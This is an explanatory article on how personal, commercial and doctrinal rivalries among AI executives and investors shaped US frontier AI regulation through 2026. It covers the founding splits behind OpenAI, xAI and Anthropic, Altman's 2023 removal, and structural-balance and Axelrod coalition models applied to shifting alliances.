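# Rivalries and coalitions among AI leaders and their effect on AI regulation

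## The people, the companies and the disputes over AI rules

Quarrels and alliances among the executives and investors who run the largest AI companies have helped determine which safety-oriented AI rules in the United States passed, which were weakened and which failed. These are binding rules to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems, such as testing, audits, incident reports or a power to block a release. The executives and investors disagree about such rules, and they lobby legislators, advise presidents, fund election campaigns and sue one another.

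Most of the proposed rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so laws often go by the amount of computation used in training. The federal framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover only companies that also have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Companies also argue about these thresholds because they determine who has to comply.

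The companies that train frontier models are called labs, although they are now large businesses. The leading American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of SpaceX. Some labs keep their models closed, which means that customers use them over the internet and the company keeps the model files. Others publish these files, known as open weights, for anyone to download and run.

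### The main figures

In September 2026 The New York Times, in *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, sorted the executives into camps. Dario Amodei wanted to slow down. Jensen Huang, David Sacks and Marc Andreessen wanted to speed up, with Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg in the middle. Sam Altman and Musk had shifted over the years. Some of those labels have since needed adjusting, mainly because of the statements of November 30 that VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. By early December the positions were these:

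| Person | Company or office | Commercial interest | Position on frontier rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman | CEO and president of OpenAI | Sells closed models, including ChatGPT | Shared limits on how far AI may exceed people; consistent federal safety requirements |
| Dario Amodei | CEO of Anthropic | Sells closed models, under the name Claude | Federal law with audits and a power to block training or release; states free to go further |
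| Elon Musk | CEO of SpaceX and Tesla | Competes with OpenAI through xAI | A slower pace, but wary of an overseer that the big labs would steer |
| Demis Hassabis | Chair of Google DeepMind, chief scientist of Alphabet | Alphabet sells its own frontier models | A testing body that industry pays for and the federal government oversees; a global pact on human control |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chair and CEO of Meta | Builds an open AI ecosystem; buys Nvidia's chips | Each lab answers for its own safety; competition and liability are incentive enough |
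| Jensen Huang | President and CEO of Nvidia | Sells the chips that most of the industry runs on | No new rules; apply existing liability law first |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in technology companies | Against regulation, which he has likened to Prohibition |
| David Sacks | Co-chair of the president's science and technology council | His venture firm holds stakes in SpaceX and many AI startups | Against costly mandates; a light federal approach in place of state laws |

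Most of these positions suit the business of the person who holds them. In *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*, a Korean report that draws on the Financial Times, 정 (2026) notes that Nvidia sells more chips the faster AI grows, and that Meta fears rules that favour large makers of closed models. Companies that ask for rules face the same suspicion. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying, about double the year before, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about triple. The Financial Times interpreted this as both companies trying to head off excessive regulation and help write the rest. The fit between position and profit is a good reason to examine these positions more closely, but it does not prove a motive.

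### What divides them

Testing before release looks like common ground. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan in July 2026, and *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent tests and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. It is harder to settle whether anyone outside the company can block a release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a vetting regime that Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* describes as voluntary. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases. Sacks objects that testing and audits are fixed costs, which a big lab can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. The result would be regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they regulate. Exempting small developers, as Anthropic's thresholds do, is one way to answer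 this objection. But safety advocates point out that small models carry risks of their own, especially if they can be downloaded, so the exemption would leave some of those risks unaddressed.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (2026) reports that Huang told CBS News that existing law on cybersecurity and damage should come first, and that Zuckerberg likewise thinks liability gives labs enough reason to be careful. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a passage in which Amodei supports both regulation and liability, and says that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. The disagreement depends mainly on whether the prospect of damages changes conduct early enough. It may not if the harm would exceed what the company could pay or if nobody could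 trace it to a particular model.

Another dispute is over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. Under preemption, a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies that favour it want one set of rules instead of fifty, while opponents answer that Congress has written almost nothing to replace the state laws. When Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in an opinion piece that CNA summarised in *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Later versions were narrower. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year preemption of state laws on how developers build models, but not of state laws on how people use them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026)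 reports that the laws it would have displaced included California's rule on publishing summaries of training data.

The dispute over open weights is about whether spreading powerful AI is more dangerous than concentrating it. Huang and Zuckerberg fear that a few gatekeepers will control the technology, while Amodei fears that nobody can recall a model's capabilities once its weights are released. The argument intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance with open weights. That month Huang rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open models, as Axios recounts in *AI's manifesto war*. Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing and tighter control of chips and of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, but he did not ask for a ban.

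Amodei and Huang oppose each other on chip exports to China. Tighter controls would reduce Nvidia's sales and hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so both men have a commercial interest in the outcome. Amodei supports three pending bills on chips. Huang's standing in the dispute weakened in November, when he resigned over his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that may have passed Nvidia chips to China. TechRadar's *'Mr. Huang's reinstatement poses no national security risk'* gives the background. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, and in December he told Congress that he had not known of any chips being diverted.

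These disputes contribute to the argument over how fast AI development should proceed. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Altman says that pacing means progressing more slowly than otherwise possible, not stopping, according to Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Zuckerberg would let each lab set its own speed. Those who resist a slowdown usually cite China. Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months in a June 2026 interview, reported by Moriarty (2026) in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, but he too rejects an outright pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

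### Where the disputes play out

State legislatures have acted sooner than Congress. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to disclose safety information, and Anthropic backed all three. In Congress, the Obernolte-Trahan draft ran to 269 pages and could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

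A president can act alone, which makes personal access valuable. Huang and Zuckerberg both sit on the science and technology council that Sacks co-chairs. The administration can also restrict individual products. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department directive cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models on June 12, 2026. The company could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone.

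The main instrument in elections is the super PAC, a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Courts hear the founders' private disputes as well as challenges to the companies' conduct. International meetings have so far produced declarations but little that is binding. On November 30, Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

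### Coalitions and kinds of rivalry

A coalition is a group of people or organisations that act together on a policy question, whether or not they agree on anything else. Musk agreed with Amodei when he posted that "Dario is right", but that did not put them in a coalition, as a joint letter, a shared lobbying position or a common fund would. Membership also varies by question. OpenAI signed Huang's letter on open weights in July and allied with Anthropic on pacing in September.

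Rivalries need to be sorted in the same way. A personal rivalry is a grievance between individuals, usually with a shared past. Evidence of it appears in private messages and testimony, and the best sign is that the two remain hostile even when they agree on policy. For example, Musk was still suing OpenAI in September 2026, when he and Altman both endorsed a slower pace.

AI companies compete for customers, staff, investment and chips. This rivalry may be influencing a company's position on regulation if the position changes when its business does, or if the company proposes a rule that would burden a competitor more than itself.

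In a doctrinal rivalry, people differ over what the danger is and who should hold the power to prevent it. Altman described such a difference with Anthropic in an October 2026 interview. Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026) summarises the interview, in which he rejected as unacceptable the idea that one San Francisco lab should control the technology and hand out its benefits in order to avoid the risks. A doctrine is most credible when its holders stated it before they had a business to protect, or keep to it when doing so hurts their business. Altman, for example, was writing about the threat of superhuman machine intelligence in 2015. Claims of sacrifice need more care because they tend to come from those who say they made the sacrifice. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports one such claim, a statement in which OpenAI says that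 it paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost".

A single quarrel often involves all of this. Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others in 2015, left its board in 2018, accuses it in court of abandoning its nonprofit purpose, and competes with it through xAI. This happens because a person who leaves a lab over how to build AI needs money, staff and computing power to do it differently, and so has to start a company. After that, both sides have revenue at stake in the disagreement. Evidence of a commercial motive in such a case does not show that the person's stated beliefs about AI are insincere.

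### How far to trust the sources

Emails and messages in court exhibits are often the best evidence of motive, because people wrote them at the time and mostly didn't expect strangers to read them. But lawyers choose which ones to show, and a message can mislead without the rest of its thread. Election filings are reliable for amounts and dates, which the law requires them to include. They are less reliable for tracing the source of the money when a donor is an organisation that keeps its backers private, and they never include the donor's reasons for giving. A company's letter on a bill shows its public position on that date, but it may also be a bargaining move, and the company may have asked for amendments in private before writing it.

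Unnamed officials are often the only source for what happened in a White House meeting, and reporting based on them calls for the most caution. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that a last-minute call from Sacks in May 2026 persuaded Trump to scrap a stricter order on AI models. The weaker order of June 2 is on the public record, but the account of the call comes from unnamed people, who may include colleagues who lost the argument. Accounts differ even on simple facts. In Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, a presidential adviser said Sacks would remain AI and crypto czar in his new role, while the Hindustan Times article reports that he left the czar's post in March.

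### Main policy fights, 2023 to December 2026

- **March 2023:** Musk and others sign an open letter asking labs to pause the training of powerful systems for six months.
- **May 2023:** Altman tells the Senate that he favours regulation of powerful models.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs an order requiring developers of the largest models to report safety tests.
- **September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a frontier safety bill.
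- **January 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's order.
- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an order against state AI rules; New York enacts the RAISE Act.
- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs the order on voluntary vetting.
- **June 4, 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan release their draft with three years of preemption.
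- **July 23, 2026:** The two introduce its frontier safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act.
- **September 12–14, 2026:** Amodei calls for a slower pace; Altman, Hassabis and Musk back him; Trump refuses.
- **September 29, 2026:** Labs sign a voluntary accord at the White House.
- **October 4, 2026:** Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force", as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*.
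- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats win control of Congress from January.
- **November 30, 2026:** Amodei asks for binding law; Altman and Brockman propose shared limits among labs.
- **December 4, 2026:** Congress has three major frontier proposals before it, none preempting stronger state laws, by the count of Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

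## How quarrels inside AI companies produced rival companies

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all began after someone fell out with the people running an existing lab. The sequence was much the same each time. People disagreed about who should control AI and how carefully to build it, and some of them left to start a company that they presented as the safer choice. The new company then took public positions on regulation that set it apart from the old one. Sincere conviction could explain this, but so could commercial interest, since a newcomer needs to stand out and often gains from rules that slow the leader. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask whether someone who knew only a company's market position would have predicted its stance.

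### Musk, Page and the founding of OpenAI

Elon Musk told a jury in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that the company exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, insulted him (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk said that they spoke in 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, and that Page predicted an AI utopia and called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over future digital life, for worrying about the risks. This is a plaintiff's account, and it gives Page's side only in Musk's words.

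Emails from the time focus more on competition. In a May 2015 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He added that their project would obviously support all regulation. A month later he suggested holding back a planned letter on regulation until the lab was under way.

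OpenAI launched that December as a nonprofit that promised to spread its technology widely. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything would help it recruit in the meantime, and Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI's early support for regulation and openness mostly fit its market position. It had no products, so it had little to lose from rules that would also bind Google, and openness attracted researchers who could earn more elsewhere. But its market position does not explain why Musk gave at least $38 million to an organisation that could not pay him a return. In February 2016 he told Brockman privately that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", which suggests he meant what he said about the danger of AI.

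### Musk's departure and xAI

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money for the computing power they needed. They discussed a for-profit company and quarrelled over who would run it. Musk wanted more than half the equity and initial control, though he expected his influence on the board to fall to about a quarter as the board grew. On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman objected that his terms could leave him with absolute control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would become an AGI dictator. In the same email they told Altman that they couldn't understand why the title of CEO mattered so much to him. Musk answered within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying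 with the nonprofit.

In early 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and he endorsed a plan to attach it to his car company, Tesla, whose revenue would pay for the research. He left OpenAI's board that February.

Musk later testified that he had lost trust in his co-founders because he felt they wanted a for-profit company and as large a stake in it as possible (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). Altman testified that the problem was Musk's wish for control. When the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Altman also said that Musk had lost faith in OpenAI's chances and that his departure improved morale (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes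 the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026).

The emails support parts of both accounts. Musk asked for control and predicted failure. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in September 2017 that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions. But Musk was also willing to abandon the nonprofit structure while he expected to control what replaced it.

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a for-profit company and argued that an AI built to seek the truth would be safer for humanity. Shortly before incorporating it, he signed the March 2023 pause letter. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him at the trial why he had not disclosed his plans for a company, Musk replied that it was just a non-binding letter that hundreds of others had signed, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's trial blog. A pause would have given xAI, a late starter, time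 to catch up, which could explain why he signed. His private alarm in 2016 could also explain it, so the letter is weak evidence for either motive.

### The Amodeis' departure and Anthropic

The most detailed account of the next split is a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which To Vima republished. Its reporters interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, so much of the account is recollection, years later, by people who care how the split is portrayed.

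Dario Amodei and Brockman disagreed about policy before Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016. Early that year, Brockman argued that AI developers should tell all Americans what was coming, while Amodei preferred to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. In late 2017, an adviser Amodei had hired proposed that OpenAI help coordinate AI companies with one another and with the US government. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money and suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei considered the idea close to treason and thought about quitting. If this account is accurate, he opposed strengthening authoritarian states with AI before Anthropic or its Chinese competitors existed, which makes it harder to attribute his current support for chip controls to business interests alone.

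Other quarrels were about power and credit. After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and then learned that Altman had told those two that they could fire him. Amodei and his sister Daniela, who co-led the work on language models, kept Brockman off that project. Amodei was angry that he learned late that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama. Altman later accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, saying another executive had told him. Daniela called in the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said it. Altman remembers accusing them only of political behaviour.

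Sutskever was less sympathetic to Amodei. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, he had written that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He said he did not know Amodei's exact conditions, but he thought they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

When Altman asked Amodei to stay in late 2020, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to do good by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which research safety and deal with the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. He, Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues then left to found Anthropic. The Information reported that they left because they were concerned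 OpenAI was commercialising its technology too quickly.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to emphasise safety, whether or not its founders cared about it, because OpenAI was ahead and a reputation for care was one way to compete. Anthropic staff call their brand strategy the "healthy alternative". The company's decision to hold back its first model is harder to explain commercially, since a young company with no product had good reason to release one. Anthropic later said that it trained a version of Claude in early 2022 and kept it from the public while it did safety research.

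### The removal and return of Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to put humanity's safety before the company's success, and it could fire Altman, the CEO. Sutskever had thought for at least a year that Altman should go, but waited until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. In autumn 2023 he sent three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Farrow and Marantz (2026) read Sutskever's memos for *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, a New Yorker investigation, and found that he also accused Altman of deceiving people about safety protocols.

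The board fired Altman that November. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that there was no single cause, but cited concerns about his honesty and his resistance to oversight. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). Piedmont Exedra reports that another director, Tasha McCauley, described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was really supervising the for-profit business when the safety stakes were about to rise.

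Altman says he is honest and attributes the criticism to his tendency to avoid conflict. His adviser Chris Lehane called the firing a coup by effective altruists, followers of a movement devoted to doing the most good, many of whom consider AI an existential threat. Sutskever's testimony supports Altman on some points. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from one executive, Mira Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her claims with the people involved. Murati stands by everything she shared. Sutskever also called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He still owns a stake in OpenAI and believes the company is probably paying his legal fees, so his concessions to Altman's side deserve more caution than his criticisms.

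Altman was back in less than five days. Sutskever signed a letter supporting his return and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats on the board.

Of the four splits, this is the clearest case of a decision that market position would not have predicted. A year after ChatGPT, OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its CEO. Executives warned that the company would not survive without him. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, which helps explain how the board could remove him against the company's commercial interest. But the board could not make the decision last because executives and employees opposed it.

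This quarrel also led to a new company, though less directly. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. He testified that he left because he had a new research idea that suited a new company, and he did not mention the fight with Altman.

### The Altman-Amodei quarrel

The weekend after the firing, OpenAI's directors talked with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever did not know who made the first approach, but The Information reported at the time that the board did. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled Toner as its strongest supporter. A month earlier, she had published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, and he thought it nearly "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, a June 2026 Reuters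 report republished by Daily Sabah, found that news of the proposal infuriated many OpenAI employees and that their anger lasted.

The quarrel became much more public in 2026. In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI, without naming it, for putting ads in its chatbot, and Altman called them deceptive. On February 19, at a summit in New Delhi, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the technology executives on stage to join hands and raise them. Altman and Amodei, who were standing side by side, did not (Vengattil, 2026, *Modi's AI unity pose turns awkward for Altman and Amodei*). Altman later said he had been confused about what to do (Business Today, 2026, *Sam Altman on awkward on-stage scene with Dario Amodei*). The picture went viral, but the companies' election spending is better evidence about policy. Quartz reports that Anthropic announced a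 $20 million donation that month to a group supporting candidates who favour AI safeguards, while a super PAC that Brockman backed was spending against one of those candidates.

Anthropic then fell out with the Pentagon over how the military may use AI. The government barred it from Pentagon business and Anthropic sued, while Altman announced that OpenAI would do classified work for the Pentagon. Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff. He had already told colleagues that the court fight between Altman and Musk was like one between Hitler and Stalin. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products and made opposite choices with the same customer. Market position alone does not explain this well, although losing the contract in such a dispute also suits a company that advertises its caution.

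By June, Anthropic and OpenAI were competing to go public first. Anthropic announced a confidential filing on June 1, and OpenAI followed a week later. OpenAI was also telling investors that Anthropic overstated its revenue by counting money it later passed on to partners such as Amazon and Google. Anthropic answered that it followed established accounting practice.

### Effect on the pace of development

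Rivalry with Anthropic seems to have brought forward the launch of ChatGPT, the most important product launch of the period. OpenAI officials had considered releasing a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT came out on November 30. Reuters reported this, citing four unnamed people. If they are right, fear of Anthropic brought the launch forward by perhaps four months. OpenAI already had the models and at least two assistant projects, so the rivalry did not create the technology. But the launch upset the plans of much larger companies, so its effect on the industry's pace was probably greater than those few months suggest.

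OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to react to each other. Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, after OpenAI succeeded with them in 2024. OpenAI put more resources into its coding product after Anthropic improved Claude Code in late 2025. Close competitors do this in any industry, whether or not their leaders dislike each other. Competition with DeepMind had similar effects on OpenAI years before Anthropic existed. In December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff, and OpenAI promptly raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000.

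The larger effect of personal hostility may have been to make it harder for the labs to stop racing. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 committed the company to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to start assisting that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. According to Tech Brew, Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI show that he argued for such a clause. The commitment works only if OpenAI's leaders trust the other project, and after 2020 an obvious candidate was Anthropic, whose founders had quit OpenAI. The hostile reaction in 2023 to the idea of merging the two companies suggests that the commitment would be difficult to carry out.

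### Personal or commercial motives

The argument that personality drives policy starts from how few people are involved. Goldman (2026) saw the fight over the Pentagon as a sign that a few people hold too much power over AI's future. The history partly supports her. If Amodei had been able to work with Brockman, or if Musk had accepted less control, there might have been fewer labs and fewer separate lobbying operations.

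It is harder to show that personal dislike determines what the companies ask of legislators, because their positions have changed while the hostility has persisted. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incidents, according to a headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page. The rivals' agreement on a slower pace followed in September. An old grudge cannot explain why a company changed its position in a particular month. New incidents, new competitors and a coming share sale are more plausible explanations.

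AI leaders can also disagree about regulation without having fallen out. Mark Zuckerberg took no part in any of these splits. By April 2016 he had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical", and a journalist asked Musk's office to respond. Ten years later, Zuckerberg still opposes new rules for frontier AI, as one would expect given Meta's business.

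## Why the alliances shift: common opponents and business ties

Old grudges cannot explain the several sudden alliances between rival AI leaders in 2026. In February, Elon Musk accused Anthropic of hating Western civilisation, but in May he leased it an entire data centre. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei would not join hands on stage in February, but by September their companies were discussing shared safety standards.

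Two older theories could explain why the alliances shift. Structural balance theory, from social psychology, is based on common friends and enemies. In a 1995 model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and four co-authors, a company weighs the benefit of a large alliance against the disadvantage of sharing it with rivals.

### Structural balance

In 1946, the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed a theory of how one person's attitudes fit together. People tend to like what their friends like, and they feel uneasy when a friend likes something they hate. Heider called three relations balanced if all were positive, or if one was positive and two were negative.

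Cartwright and Harary (1956) expressed this as arithmetic in *Structural Balance*, assigning +1 to each friendly tie and −1 to each hostile tie, then multiplying the three values around the triangle. The product is positive for three friends or for two friends with a common enemy. A negative product means the triangle is strained, which happens when one person has two friends who are enemies of each other, or when all three are enemies.

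By the same rule, a larger network is balanced if the signs of the ties in every closed loop multiply to a positive. Under Cartwright and Harary's structure theorem, a balanced network has at most two camps, with only friendly ties inside each camp and only hostile ties between them. For an unbalanced network, they measured the degree of balance as the share of closed loops that are positive.

Heider thought that strain pressures people to revise an opinion or break off a relationship, and that the tension continues if they can do neither. The theory is hard to refute because a strained triangle that never changes is also consistent with it.

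In 1967 the sociologist James Davis proposed a weaker rule, which *Balance in signed networks* (2018) explains as forbidding any closed loop with exactly one negative tie. The rule allows three mutual enemies, and it lets a network split into any number of hostile camps instead of two. This suits an industry with several competing labs, since the enemy of an enemy may just be another competitor.

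Most of the evidence comes from relations between states. Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Structural balance in complex networks* and found that balanced triangles last longer than strained ones. Triangles with two friendly ties and one hostile tie are the least durable. But strained triangles show little tendency to become balanced. The theory is therefore better at predicting which alliances will last than how the others will change.

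### Musk, Altman and Amodei in 2026

In February 2026 all three ties were hostile. Musk wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization" and asked whether any company was more hypocritical, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*. Pigman's (2026) *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* treated Anthropic's $20 million donation to a competitor of Brockman's super PAC as a sign of a bitter rift. The evidence of hostility between Musk and Altman is a long record of public insults since Musk left OpenAI in 2018, which International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* describes.

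By May, Musk's stance toward Anthropic had changed. On May 6 he wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was "impressed", Hürriyet Daily News reported, and his company and Anthropic announced their data-centre deal. His feud with Altman was in court that week. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic’s tie up with Elon Musk paves way for space data centers*, called Anthropic OpenAI's biggest competitor. Within weeks, OpenAI was telling investors that Anthropic overstated its revenue.

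In September, Altman and Musk both endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, International Business Times reported. 정 noted that Musk was still in litigation with OpenAI and described how the camps cut across existing rivalries.

| Date in 2026 | Musk–Altman | Altman–Amodei | Musk–Amodei | Product | Cartwright and Harary's rule | Davis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | − | − | − | − | Strained | Allowed |
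| May | − | − | + | + | Balanced | Allowed |
| September | − | + | + | − | Strained | Not allowed |

The change between February and May is what Cartwright and Harary's rule predicts: a strained triangle became balanced when two people with a common opponent became friends. But the rule does not predict which two. The triangle would have been equally balanced if Altman and Amodei had made peace, with Musk as their common opponent.

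The change between May and September was the opposite of what both rules predict. A balanced triangle became strained and took the form least durable among states. The theory predicted one of the two changes correctly, which is no better than a coin toss, and two changes are too few to test it. The May deal needs a closer look because it is the best example of the theory working.

### Musk's data centre and Anthropic

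Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Musk's xAI had built. The site has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Two weeks later SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, disclosed the terms in the filing for its share offering (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. The agreements also cover some capacity at a newer site, Colossus II.

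The total is nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so only about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion, is firmly committed at any time. That is still enough money to give both companies a reason to avoid insulting each other.

Jones read the deal as a way for Musk to hurt Altman by giving OpenAI's main rival a big win. The timing fits, since the trial was under way. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes a different account from Musk. He had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier in the year, but now said that nobody he met there had "set off my evil detector", and that he was content to lease Colossus 1 because his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

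The commercial reasons are enough to explain the deal without either story. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion, and it was rationing access to its products because it lacked computing power. SpaceX gained a large customer just before selling shares to the public, according to Reuters, as cited in The Insider's *Anthropic договорилась о сделке со SpaceX Илона Маска*. SpaceX also had trouble using the site itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports mismatched chips and delays in the links between Colossus 1 and the company's other data centres.

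SpaceX's next moves also suggest a business motive. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, for $150 million a month through 2029. By late November, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, rent from those two companies made up more than half of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX was renting to Google even though Musk had helped found OpenAI to keep Google from controlling AI. Google also competes with OpenAI, so spite towards OpenAI remains a possible motive, but any company with spare capacity would have signed the same leases. Whether SpaceX would offer OpenAI the same terms would be a much better test of the two explanations.

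Rent from Anthropic gave Musk a reason to stop attacking the company, but not to accept the rules it favored. He backed Amodei on pace in September, yet he also lobbied against the standards body that Anthropic and other large labs wanted.

### Axelrod's model of alliances between competitors

Structural balance does not account for money or market share. *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, a 1995 article by Axelrod and his co-authors, focuses on both. It examines computer companies that had to choose between two versions of the Unix operating system.

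A technical standard is worth more when more companies support it, because customers and programmers follow the larger group. So a firm wants to join a big alliance. But members of the winning alliance still have to sell against one another, and a firm profits less from a standard it shares with companies that make similar products for similar customers. In simplified notation:

**benefit of joining = S − αD − βC**

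S is the combined size of the other members, D is the combined size of the distant rivals among them, and C is the combined size of the close rivals. The weights α and β measure how much a firm minds being allied with distant and close rivals, respectively, and β is larger than α.

For example, suppose α is 0.25 and β is 1.5. One alliance contains a close rival of size 4 and a distant rival of size 3, so joining it is worth 7 − 0.75 − 6 = 0.25. The other contains two distant rivals of size 2 each, so joining it is worth 4 − 1 = 3. The firm therefore joins the smaller alliance to avoid its close rival.

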